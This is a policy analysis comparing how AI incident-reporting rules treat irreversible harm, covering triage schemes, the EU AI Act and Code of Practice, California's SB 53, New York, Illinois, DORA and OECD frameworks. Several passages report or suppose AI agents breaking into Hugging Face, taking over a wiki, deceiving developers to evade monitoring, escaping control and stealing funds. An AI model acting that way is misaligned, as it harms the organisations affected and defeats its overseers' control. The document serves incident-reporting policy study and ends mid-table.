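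The psychological-harm case also showed that a harm that continues every week in many countries would always meet the criterion for international spread. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors such as signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. If such a harm were permanently escalated, escalation would soon stop identifying unusual incidents. Gomez and colleagues suggest that developers instead set a normal range and report unusual increases, as banks do with fraud losses. The rate alone would not be enough to judge reversibility, because it could stay level while fewer of the affected people recovered.

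### Irreversibility as a property of the type of harm

Gomez and colleagues also compared existing rules and found that AI incident law treats irreversibility as a feature of certain types of harm, not as something to assess in each incident. EU lawmakers mention it for disruption of critical infrastructure, while California lawmakers don't mention it but do cover deaths and injuries. An incident that causes moderate harm of another kind is not handled any faster if the harm is permanent.

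Relying on the type of harm does help in the first hours, because nobody needs to estimate D to know that a death is irreversible, and two officials are likely to agree about it. It works less well when the same type of harm can be reversible or irreversible. A court can restore a person wrongly removed from the electoral register if she appeals in March, but not in time to vote if she discovers the mistake on the evening of election day. Officials who looked only at the type of harm, interference with the right to vote, would classify both cases the same way.

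Officials could combine the two approaches by immediately classifying deaths as irreversible and separately estimating recovery for harms whose reversibility depends on the circumstances.

### How far the layers depend on time and money

Gomez and colleagues assign a typical timescale to each layer, from hours for containment to years for society. These timescales describe how long it takes to assess recovery, not how long recovery takes or whether it is possible. If thieves published a stolen model within an hour, for example, an assessor would know almost at once that containment had failed permanently. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped nearly $1 trillion off the value of US shares within fifteen minutes. The losses were brief, but experts still disagree about the cause.

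The table of layers is easy to misread as showing that slow harms are the irreversible ones. Time does matter elsewhere in the method, because Gomez and colleagues count a harm as effectively irreversible if reversing it would take an infeasible amount of time or money. As with the polluted lake, whether a harm counts as reversible then depends on the period considered, so an assessor has to set a deadline before estimating D.

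Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that the cost limit is a political judgement, particularly at the societal layer. Suppose faulty software wrongly rejects two million benefit claims in each of two countries. The richer government hires staff to review every claim by hand, but the poorer one cannot afford to. D is close to 0 in the first country and much higher in the second.

This difference is useful if it helps the poorer country get assistance. However, a government that could afford the review but didn't want to pay for it could also call the harm irreversible. Assessors can make such a claim easier to challenge by recording the deadline they used, the estimated cost of repair, and who would have to pay. If another government or a charity later offers the money, assessors can then revise D without investigating the damage again.

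### Ladders that combine speed and recoverability

The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, uses a simpler scale with three levels: incident, emergency and crisis. Like Canada's impact levels, the scale combines separate factors, in this case how fast a harm develops and how far people can recover from it. Caio Machado, who works at The Future Society, is also one of the researchers who worked with Gomez.

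Like those levels, it has no clear place for harm that is fast but repairable, or slow but permanent. An official could put both the overnight bank attack and the incurable infection described earlier on the middle step, and the word "emergency" would not show that the attack needed immediate action and the infection needed a cure.

The combination may be good enough for deciding whether to call in more people, because both cases need urgent work and three plain words are easier to use at night than four estimates of D. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, so even a rough scale could be an improvement. Preparation is still at an early stage. The Future Society (2026) describes closed-door meetings in Athens where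 experts discussed what institutions governments would need to prevent and prepare for serious AI incidents.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) offers two separate scales for incidents in which people lose control of an AI system. Severity covers how many people the event affects and how badly, while persistence covers how hard the harm is to interrupt. Persistence is therefore closer to the containment layer than to permanence. A nerve-gas attack has low persistence if the gas disperses in an afternoon, even though the deaths are permanent. A false debt that an agency keeps collecting through a badly designed system may be very hard to interrupt and still end in a full refund.

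## Deciding whether to report under European Union rules

Responders can revise a triage rating later, but the company that supplied the AI system has only days to decide whether it must report the incident to a public authority. Under the European Union's AI Act, the duty to report depends on whether the event was a "serious incident", and irreversibility is part of that definition for only one kind of harm.

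### The four harms in Article 3(49)

Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure"
- an infringement of EU legal obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
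- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how to apply the definition of a serious incident. The Commission took comments on the draft until 7 November 2025, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). It does not appear to have published a final version, so the draft's interpretations may still change.

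| Harm | Does reversibility matter? | Latest deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Nobody has to assess it | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health | No, temporary impairment counts | 15 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes, it must be irreversible | 2 days |
| Infringement of fundamental rights | No, but scale matters | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property | It is one of five factors | 15 days |
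| Serious harm to the environment | It is one of several factors | 15 days |

For health, the Commission adapted a list from its guidance on medical devices. Serious harm can include "temporary or permanent impairment of a body structure or a body function", a stay in hospital, or surgery to prevent such an impairment. A patient who loses the use of a hand for a month and then recovers completely has therefore suffered serious harm. The rule is practical because doctors often can't tell within 15 days whether an injury will heal.

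For property, a provider considers whether it can be restored to its former state, along with the economic impact, the property's cultural value, the effect on people's lives and any knock-on damage. For the environment, the Commission borrows four factors from an EU directive on environmental crime: the earlier condition of the environment, and how long-lasting, extensive and reversible the damage is. Duration and reversibility are separate factors here, but the same directive also covers crimes that cause "irreversible or long-lasting" damage, where either one is enough.

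The entry on fundamental rights doesn't include the word "serious", but the European Commission interprets the entry narrowly so that authorities don't receive reports that require no action. The Commission would require a report only if an infringement significantly interferes with rights on a large scale. It probably wouldn't require one if an identity-checking system wrongly turned away a single voter, but it might if the system frequently misidentified people from a particular ethnic group. A lost vote is equally irreversible in both cases. Article 7's presumption about fundamental rights doesn't apply to reporting, so it doesn't help the single voter.

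### What counts as irreversible

The Act does not define "irreversible". Taken literally, the word would cover a disruption of a power grid only if the grid never worked again. Almost no disruption would qualify, because people eventually rebuild essential services.

The Commission avoids this result by looking at physical damage and lost records. It tells providers to consider whether a disruption involves any of the following:

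- physical infrastructure that needs rebuilding, or destroyed specialist equipment that is not readily available
- contaminated water, soil or air
- essential records, such as patient data or civil registries, that nobody can reliably restore or reconstruct
- a critical point, such as a rail junction or power substation, that would take years to repair or replace
- a lost satellite that would typically take years to replace

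Only the entry on records clearly describes a loss that nobody can repair. Engineers can rebuild a substation or launch another satellite if they have enough time and money. The Commission's use of "irreversible" is therefore close to that of Gomez and colleagues, who include harm that would take an infeasible amount of time or money to reverse. But the Commission sets no general limit. It refers to years for substations and satellites but gives no period for contamination, although a polluted river might be clean again within two weeks.

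The list also focuses more on equipment than on the people who depend on it. Suppose an AI system overloads a substation and destroys a transformer that will take two years to replace. Engineers reroute the supply and restore power to every home after 40 minutes. The Commission counts destruction of key infrastructure as serious, and the long replacement time suggests that the disruption is irreversible. The provider might therefore have to report the incident within two days, despite the short outage.

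### A nine-day blackout

Suppose that software for balancing a regional grid misreads demand in January and cuts off power to two million people. The operator restores it after nine days. No equipment is damaged and no records are lost.

The blackout was serious, since the Commission's examples of serious disruption include threats to life and disruption of social and economic activities. But it does not meet the definition, because it was not irreversible. The 40-minute failure might meet the definition because of the transformer.

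The provider also has to consider what happened to people during the blackout, because the definition includes indirect harm.

| Event | Serious incident? | Latest deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Two million people lose power for nine days | No, because the disruption was reversible | None |
| A man dies when his home ventilator stops | Yes | 10 days |
| A woman spends two nights in hospital with hypothermia and recovers | Yes | 15 days |
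| A clinic's vaccines spoil | Yes, if the property loss is serious | 15 days |
| The software deliberately cut off poorer districts first | Yes, if it breached equality rights on a large scale | 15 days |

The woman and the grid both recovered fully, but only her hospital stay counts. A blackout this large would almost certainly injure someone, so the exclusion might make little difference. The exclusion matters more if a payment network fails for a weekend or trains stop for a day, because such a failure could affect millions of people without injuring anyone. The authorities might still want to know how it happened.

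Companies in sectors such as electricity, water and digital infrastructure already have to report significant disruptions under two other EU laws, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive and the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity. Both require a first notice within 24 hours, whether or not the disruption is reversible. To avoid duplicate reports, the European Commission concludes that high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure need AI Act reports only for violations of fundamental rights. If that exemption covers the blackout, only the last row of the table still requires a report under Article 73.

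The irreversibility test would then have little effect, because it would not apply to many of the systems most likely to disrupt infrastructure. But elsewhere in the draft, the Commission tells AI providers to treat a severe disruption reported under NIS2 as a serious incident if it is irreversible. These instructions are hard to reconcile. The exemption may cover companies that already report disruptions, while an outside software supplier must still report under the AI Act. The Commission does not say whether it means this.

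Under Article 73, providers of AI medical devices have to report only infringements of fundamental rights. AI components of motor vehicles are entirely exempt from the article's reporting rules, so the death of the cyclist hit by the self-driving van would not require a report under it.

### How anyone can know within two days

The Commission accepts that a provider may not yet know whether a disruption is irreversible. On the second evening of a blackout, for example, engineers may not have inspected every substation. The Commission tells the provider to submit an initial report anyway, and Article 73(5) allows that report to be incomplete.

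If the exemption does not apply, the provider could therefore have to report the blackout on day two and discover on day nine that it was never a serious incident. This is similar to Gomez and colleagues' worst-case rule for triage, and the opposite of how Canada treats unknown answers. The rule is sensible because an unnecessary report does far less harm than a late warning about a badly damaged grid. But it gives a provider that wants to avoid reporting a reason to declare early that everything is repairable. It also makes an initial report poor evidence of irreversible harm, so anyone counting irreversible disruptions should check the final findings.

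The two-day deadline leaves another gap because it runs from when the provider becomes aware of the *serious* incident. A provider could argue that a disruption isn't a serious incident until someone knows it is irreversible, which might take months. The Commission instructs providers to report in cases of doubt, which contradicts that argument, but its guidance cannot change the text of the Act.

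Reporting early also makes repair easier, because Article 73(6) bars a provider investigating an incident from altering the AI system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. The Commission's examples of such alterations include software updates, overwritten training data and modified logs. Restoring an old version might be the quickest way to stop or reverse the harm, but it could destroy evidence, so a provider that needs to do this should first preserve a copy of the current version and notify the authority.

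The organisation using the system, called the deployer, may notice the harm before the provider does. The Commission expects the deployer to inform the provider within 24 hours, and to take over the provider's reporting duties if the provider can't be reached.

### Why the deadline for a death is longer

The reporting deadlines do not rank harms by how permanent they are. A provider has up to ten days to report a death, the clearest irreversible harm, but only two days to report an irreversible disruption of infrastructure. These are outer limits, and the provider must report immediately in both cases.

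The reporting deadlines may instead reflect how soon the authorities need to act. The Commission describes reporting as an early-warning system that also allows timely corrective measures. A damaged grid can endanger more people every hour, and emergency services may need to bring in generators or water. An authority cannot help someone who has already died, and the provider may need time to find out whether its software contributed to the death. For example, investigators might have to review a patient's scans to see whether an AI system caused a doctor to miss a tumour.

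This explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because the same software may be misreading other patients' scans. In that case, the urgency depends on whether the system is still in use rather than on the kind of harm it has already caused.

Urgency is also a weak reason to require that a disruption be irreversible. An authority can often help most while a disruption is still repairable, for example by finding a spare transformer before a hospital's generators run out of fuel. Under the AI Act, the provider would have to report such a disruption within two days only if it was already irreversible or nobody could yet tell whether it was. The UN Guiding Principles deal with this better because they give priority to harms that delay would make irremediable.

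The two-day deadline also applies to a serious incident that is a "widespread infringement", meaning broadly that it breaches EU law and harms people's collective interests in several member states. This category has no irreversibility test, so a two-day deadline is not evidence that a harm was permanent. If benefits software illegally claimed debts from thousands of people in several countries, the provider might have two days to report it even if every person later received a full refund.

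### Criticism of the definition

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported broad industry criticism of vague and undefined terms in the definition of a serious incident. The Act does not define "irreversible", although the criticism was not specifically about that word.

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) raise a different objection in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, which they also made in a response to the Commission's consultation. They argue that the draft assumes an incident comes from a single failure in a single AI system, when serious harm can also build up through repeated failures or interactions between systems. Their examples include pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another and raised prices without explicit coordination.

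The irreversibility test can also miss cumulative harm. Suppose a water company's control system causes ten short pressure failures, and engineers correct each one within an hour. No single failure looks irreversible, but together they may wear out a pumping station that will take three years to replace. If the provider assesses each failure separately, it may have nothing to report until the last one.

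The best argument for the word "irreversible" is that it limits the number of reports. Without it, providers might have to report outages that technicians had already fixed, and authorities could struggle to find the cases that needed action. The word also matches the OECD's definition of a "serious AI incident", which requires a disruption of critical infrastructure to be both serious and irreversible. The Commission wants its reporting rules to align with the OECD's work where possible.

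However, the OECD's definition of an ordinary "AI incident" includes any disruption of critical infrastructure, so the nine-day blackout would count as one even though it was reversible. The AI Act contains no duty to report ordinary incidents, which leaves only the choice of whether to report the event as a serious incident.

Removing "irreversible" would mainly require providers to report serious disruptions that someone had repaired. They still would not have to report every brief outage, because the disruption would have to be serious. Repaired disruptions seem worth recording, since a nine-day blackout could reveal a fault that causes permanent damage next time. The case for removing the word is weaker where NIS2 already requires a report, although that report may not explain what the AI system did.

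### Which rules apply now

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed much of the high-risk regime.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Definition of a serious incident, Article 3(49) | 2 February 2025 |
| Incident reporting for the most capable general-purpose models, Article 55 | 2 August 2025 |
| Incident reporting for high-risk systems, Article 73 | 2 August 2026 |
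| High-risk classification and main duties for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk classification and main duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Article 73 still applies from 2 August 2026. The amended *Article 113* sets that date for the Act, with exceptions that do not include Article 73. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until the end of 2027 at the earliest. A provider can therefore argue that it has no high-risk systems to report on yet.

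This argument is probably right, because it would be odd to impose duties on a category that has no legal effect. The law firm Pinsent Masons, writing before the EU adopted the changes, also treated incident reporting as part of the delayed high-risk regime. But the EU did not explicitly postpone Article 73, so some doubt remains. A provider that must decide before December 2027 whether to report a serious incident would be safer getting legal advice than relying on the postponement alone.

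Some older systems may remain outside the rules even after those dates. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company could therefore keep using an unchanged recruitment system from 2027 without its provider having to report serious incidents under Article 73.

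The Omnibus also changes who receives some reports. If a company develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on that model, it will usually report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. Reports about systems used as safety components of critical infrastructure still go to national authorities.

National Law Review notes that the duties for general-purpose models were not delayed. So developers of the most capable models already have to report serious incidents, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them for breaking the rules.

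### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but it doesn't set a number of days. Developers can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the code's safety and security commitments.

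#### Identifying risks

Developers who follow the Code must consider several characteristics when they identify systemic risks. According to a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, these include whether a risk can materialise rapidly, potentially outpacing mitigations, and whether the damage is difficult or impossible to reverse.

Keeping velocity and irreversibility separate avoids the main weakness of the "instantaneous or irremediable" test used by OpenAI and Meta. A developer using the Code could record high velocity for the overnight bank attack, irreversibility for the incurable infection, and both for the nerve gas.

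The Code's wording is also broader than "irreversible" and includes damage that is difficult to reverse. A poisoned model that a developer could retrain at enormous cost would meet this description. Someone copying the result into a database would need to check whether repair was impossible or only expensive before recording the harm as permanent.

Loss of control is one of the risks that developers must always assess under the Code. Samwald and colleagues define it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The loss does not have to be permanent, so an hour without control could qualify. It might not qualify under Meta's framework, which covers only situations in which people cannot feasibly regain control.

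#### Reporting deadlines

The Code's deadlines are similar to those in Article 73, with one addition. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them as follows:

| Event | Latest deadline for first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
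| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A developer has to report within two days even if it only reasonably suspects that its model caused the disruption. That rule covers uncertainty about the cause, not about whether the disruption is irreversible. The Commission's instruction to report when irreversibility is unclear appears in its guidance on high-risk systems, which does not cover general-purpose models. The instruction therefore does not bind a developer of a general-purpose model, though a cautious one would follow it.

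The five-day category has no irreversibility test, although stolen weights may be impossible to recover once copied. Five days is a long time to wait before reporting the kind of theft that Gomez and colleagues would escalate immediately, but the duty to report without undue delay still applies.

After the first report, a developer updates the AI Office every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submits a final report within 60 days of its resolution. "Resolved" presumably means that the developer has dealt with the cause and taken any corrective measures. A resolved incident may still have left permanent harm, since otherwise an incident involving a death could never be resolved.

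#### OpenAI's reports in 2026

A report may reveal little about whether harm was reversible. OpenAI informed the AI Office after its models broke into Hugging Face during testing in July 2026. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the incident reportable under the Act but warn that future ones might not be. The break-in seems to fit the Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches, so OpenAI would not have needed to show that any damage was irreversible.

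The other case involved a dormant German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report, but did not confirm when or under which provision. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the event met the legal definition. Nobody had died, critical infrastructure kept working, and there was no obvious serious harm to property or breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

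Hennis suggests that the Code makes cautious reporting easier because its signatories recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". OpenAI had also just said that it needed to disclose more, so interpreting its duties narrowly would have been awkward. If Hennis is right about the definition, OpenAI reported an event that was probably repairable and that it may not have had to report. Under the same definition, the provider of the software behind a nine-day blackout might have no duty to report the disruption itself.

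The Code also requires developers to take account of near misses, which the Act does not mention. As Hennis points out, a near miss can prompt a developer to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model, even if it has no incident that it must report to the AI Office. A developer could therefore use a narrowly avoided blackout to improve its safeguards without having to decide whether the damage would have been irreversible.

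## Deciding whether to report under rules based on casualties, cost and time

In California, New York and Illinois, the duty of developers of the most capable AI models to report an incident depends on deaths, injuries, property damage and certain kinds of deception by a model. These developers don't have to decide whether harm is irreversible, whereas a European provider may have two days to decide whether a disruption is. The EU's rules for banks are similar to the state rules, with thresholds for the number of customers affected, the duration in hours and the cost in euros.

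### Critical safety incidents

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
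- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property loss. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did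 it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses similar casualty and damage figures.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) take the second category to require actual harm above those figures. The wording might also cover a smaller harm from a risk that could have been catastrophic, but their reading is more natural.

These rules take permanence into account only through the harms they list. Death is permanent, but the list also includes injuries, which can heal, and the loss of property that owners can get back. If a model that its developer can no longer control moves a laboratory robot and the robot sprains a technician's wrist, the developer has to report the incident even if the wrist heals in three weeks.

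A developer may never be able to recover stolen model weights, but it doesn't have to report the theft under the first category until someone is hurt. Even if the weights were worth $2 billion, the theft would not fall into the second category, because the model itself did none of the listed things. Amendments narrowed the bill by limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

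SB 53 has a second definition of a critical safety incident in its whistleblower protections. Under that definition, a theft of model weights counts if it damages property, even if nobody is injured. But the definition only helps determine which employees the law protects, so it doesn't widen the company's duty to report.

### Three states and their deadlines

New York and Illinois have adopted California's definition and thresholds. New York's *S. 8828* rewrote the state's RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois enacted SB 315 as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. California's law is already in force, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027.

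| State | Usual deadline | When the time starts to run | Deadline for imminent danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | 24 hours |
| New York | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so | 24 hours |
| Illinois | 72 hours | The developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | 24 hours |

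According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), New York's governor proposed a 15-day deadline, the same as California's, and would have required a report only once an incident had definitely happened. Legislators negotiated the shorter deadline and the "reasonable belief" standard. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois matched New York's deadline.

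The reasonable-belief standard helps when nobody has finished adding up the damage. Three days after a cyberattack, estimates might range from $600 million to $1.4 billion. A developer in California could argue that it had not yet discovered a critical safety incident, but one in New York or Illinois with a best estimate of $1.1 billion would probably have to report. The standard doesn't help anyone judge whether the damage is permanent, because permanence doesn't affect whether the incident qualifies.

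If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Suppose a runaway model has killed a hospital patient. California gives the developer 15 days to report if it has since shut the model down, but only 24 hours if the model still controls other patients' ventilators. The death is permanent in both cases, and the deadlines differ only because of the danger to other patients.

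Basing the 24-hour deadline on physical danger is sensible, but it leaves out other urgent threats. The deadline would not apply if a model were about to erase the only copy of a country's land registry, even though officials might still have time to disconnect the server. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company would give that threat high priority because delay would make the harm irremediable.

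### A stolen fund and forty patients

Two invented cases show that whether a harm meets the reporting thresholds can have little to do with whether it can be reversed. In the first, an AI agent acting without human oversight steals $1.2 billion from an investment fund. Police trace the money and return all of it six weeks later, so the investors lose only the interest, about $5.5 million at 4% a year.

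In the other case, an agent breaks into a clinic and publishes the therapy notes of 40 patients. Nobody is physically hurt, and the clinic loses $300,000 worth of equipment and data. Strangers copy the notes before anyone can take them down.

| | Stolen fund | Published therapy notes |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and serious injuries | None | None |
| Property lost or damaged | $1.2 billion | $300,000 |
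| Share of the $1 billion threshold | 120% | 0.03% |
| Residual harm | About $5.5 million of interest | The patients' loss of privacy |
| Must the developer report it? | Yes | No |

The developer might have to report the clinic attack if the agent had also deceived the developer in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk. The developer would then be reporting because of the deception, and would have to do so even if no patient's notes had leaked.

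Assigning a dollar value to the patients' privacy would hardly change the result. At $20,000 per patient, the agent would have to expose more than 50,000 patients for the harm to pass $1 billion. Privacy also probably doesn't count as property, although SB 53 includes "intangible property".

The result for the fund depends on measuring the loss before anyone recovers the money, and SB 53 has no rule about this. A developer that subtracted the returned money would get a loss of $5.5 million and might conclude that it had nothing to report. Counting the full loss is the better reading, since the fund did lose $1.2 billion and nobody could have known within 15 days that the police would recover the money. But until this is settled, a developer has some room to use reversibility as an excuse for not reporting.

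State lawmakers could fairly reply that they wrote these laws for catastrophes, and that privacy law would probably require the clinic to report the leak. That report would protect the patients to some extent, but it may never reach the officials who oversee the developer, who would want to know that its agent broke into a clinic's computer systems.

### Major incidents at financial firms

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022) is the Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA. It covers failures of computer systems, including AI systems, at 20 types of financial firm. Firms must report "major" incidents, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the thresholds.

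| Criterion | A firm meets the threshold if |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | The incident affects more than 10% of the service's clients, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10% of average daily transactions (among other tests) |
| Reputation | The media cover it or different clients complain repeatedly (among other tests) |
| Time | It lasts over 24 hours, or a service supporting critical functions is down for over 2 hours |
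| Geography | It has an impact in at least two EU countries |
| Data | The loss harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Cost | The firm loses more than €100,000 |

An incident is major if it affects critical services and meets at least two of these thresholds. A malicious intrusion into those services that may lead to data loss is major even if it meets no other threshold.

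Suppose a bank with two million customers uses AI to detect fraud. The system fails and locks 120,000 customers out of the payment service for three hours. The incident counts as major because of the number of customers affected and the length of the outage, even if every payment goes through that evening and nobody is worse off.

A month later, a smaller fault locks out 40 customers for 90 minutes. One couple cannot send the deposit on a house before the deadline, and the seller accepts another offer. The fault affects 0.002% of customers, lasts under two hours and costs the bank €15,000 in repairs, so the incident is not major, although the couple have permanently lost the house.

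Now suppose a newspaper covers the story and the bank pays the couple €110,000 in compensation. The coverage meets the threshold for reputation and the payment takes the bank's costs above €100,000, so the incident becomes major. If the bank had refused to pay, it might not have had to report the incident. The Commission counts compensation as a cost to the firm, which is reasonable for measuring the firm's losses but means that an incident can be classed as more severe because the bank compensated its customers.

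The Commission is clearer than California's lawmakers about recovered money. Firms must add up their losses "without accounting for financial recoveries", so a bank that gets stolen money back still counts the full amount stolen. Data can also count as lost whether it is "temporarily or permanently inaccessible". Both rules make incidents quicker to classify but remove information about whether anyone repaired the damage.

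### Recovery targets

DORA deals with recovery elsewhere, in its rules about preparing for failures. According to Advisera's *Article 12*, firms must set the two recovery objectives described earlier, for downtime and for lost data, separately for each function.

For example, a stockbroker might allow two hours of downtime and 15 minutes of lost data. Its system crashes at noon and is running again at 1.30 p.m., with all records up to 11.50 a.m. The firm has met both targets. But the lost data include an order a customer placed at 11.55 a.m. to sell shares worth €20,000. By the time she notices, the price has fallen by 10%, and she has lost €2,000.

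The broker could fully repair her loss by paying her the €2,000, but whether it does so has no effect on either target. A customer who missed the deadline for a house purchase would be worse off, because money would not get the house back, but the broker would perform just as well against its targets.

Firms have considerable freedom in choosing these recovery targets. Under a recital reproduced by Springlex (2022), they can take full account of how critical a function is and their own business needs, but they must assess the potential effect on market efficiency. This assessment extends beyond a firm's own systems to the market as a whole, but it doesn't cover whether each customer can recover. A target is what the firm plans to achieve, so someone filling in an incident record should use the recovery it actually achieved.

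### The argument over countable thresholds

The main argument for numerical criteria is that different people will reach the same answer quickly. California's lawmakers wanted reporting to be "standardized, and objective", and the European Commission wanted criteria that 20 types of firm could apply consistently. A bank knows the same day how long its service was down, whereas the later recovery layers used in triage can take weeks or years to assess.

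Gomez and colleagues found that thresholds without a quantitative test, such as the EU AI Act's category for breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, risk being impractical under time pressure. They recommend agreeing on measurable proxies for such legal terms before an incident happens, and testing them on real cases.

Numerical thresholds also make it harder to avoid a report by being optimistic. A European provider may avoid the AI Act's two-day deadline by calling a disruption repairable, but predicting that customers will be unharmed does not exempt a bank from DORA's two-hour threshold.

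This defence works better for DORA than for the state laws, whose criteria are only partly countable. Fifty-one deaths are easy to count, but "serious injury", "loss of control" and "materially increased catastrophic risk" all require judgement. It might take months to establish whether an incident meets the $1 billion threshold. DORA lets firms estimate costs and client numbers when they don't have exact figures. SB 53 has no such rule, although developers may amend a report later.

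Arnold and Llerena argue that the state thresholds are far too high for a basic reporting duty. If developers report only mass deaths or enormous damage, they will tell governments little that isn't already in the news. Their main example is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which caused no physical injury and limited financial harm. Only the deception category could apply. Writing in July 2026, they thought it unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and harder still to show that the incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

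Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm has occurred, along with other events that are unexpected or that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures. The theft of the weights would then be reported while there was still time to look for the thieves. Companies would have to file more reports, but Arnold and Llerena consider this manageable because the states require so little information in each one. They would allow more time for many of these reports so that companies could deal with the incident first.

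The state thresholds also apply to one incident at a time, which Gomez and colleagues warn can miss harms that build up across related events. If the same flaw in a model led to 30 separate thefts of $50 million each, the total would be $1.5 billion, but no single theft would reach the $1 billion threshold. DORA partly solves this by requiring firms to treat recurring incidents as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, appear to have the same root cause and together meet the criteria. The gap in the state laws therefore comes from their "single incident" wording, not from their use of numbers.

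The same is true of permanent harm, which people can also count. A regulator could require a developer to report how many people hadn't got back their money, records or accounts after 30 days. The stolen fund took six weeks to recover, so the count would include every investor on day 30 and none by day 45. The 40 patients would still be left out unless the regulator also counted people whose private information strangers had copied.

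A 30-day count would come too late for the first report, but a developer could include it in an amended one. The forms in all three states must currently cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer could say in the description that the harm was permanent, but doesn't have to. Arnold and Llerena would ask OpenAI many more questions, including whether any harm is continuing and how hard it was to stop, but not whether Hugging Face could recover everything it lost.

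## Recording reversibility in incident databases

Companies' reports to regulators rarely reach the public, so researchers who want to know how many AI harms were permanent rely mainly on incident databases. The OECD identified reversibility as a dimension of harm in 2023 but did not include a field for it in its reporting framework or database.

### From the OECD's list to its reporting framework

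The OECD's *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (2023) drew on more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws to identify eleven dimensions of harm. Perset and Aranda (2024) reproduce the list in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, with possible criteria for each dimension. The criterion for reversibility is "Harm is reversible/irreversible", and the criterion for timeframe is "Short, medium, long term; within a certain period".

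The two dimensions are separate, but "long term" is ambiguous, since it could describe a harm that starts in ten years or one that lasts ten years. The choice between reversible and irreversible also omits harms that can be partly repaired.

Perset and Aranda expected the OECD's future reporting framework to address both dimensions, but their own definitions make little use of them. A "serious AI incident" must be irreversible only when the harm is disruption of critical infrastructure, as in the EU AI Act. An "AI disaster" is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed "its capacity to cope, using its own resources". Its effects can be immediate and localised, or widespread and long-lasting.

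The reference to resources in the OECD's definition of an AI disaster comes closest to recoverability, but it concerns who can manage the recovery, not whether recovery is possible. An island that needs foreign engineers to restore its water supply may have suffered a disaster even if everyone has clean water again within a month. Gomez and colleagues describe an AI disaster as "potentially irreversible", which will often be true but is not part of the OECD's definition.

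In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 possible criteria from four sources and kept 29. Ten of the 29 appeared in at least three of the sources, and the other 19 added details that the ten did not cover. None of the criteria they kept is about reversibility or duration.

| Criterion | What a reporter can enter | What remains unknown |
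|---|---|---|
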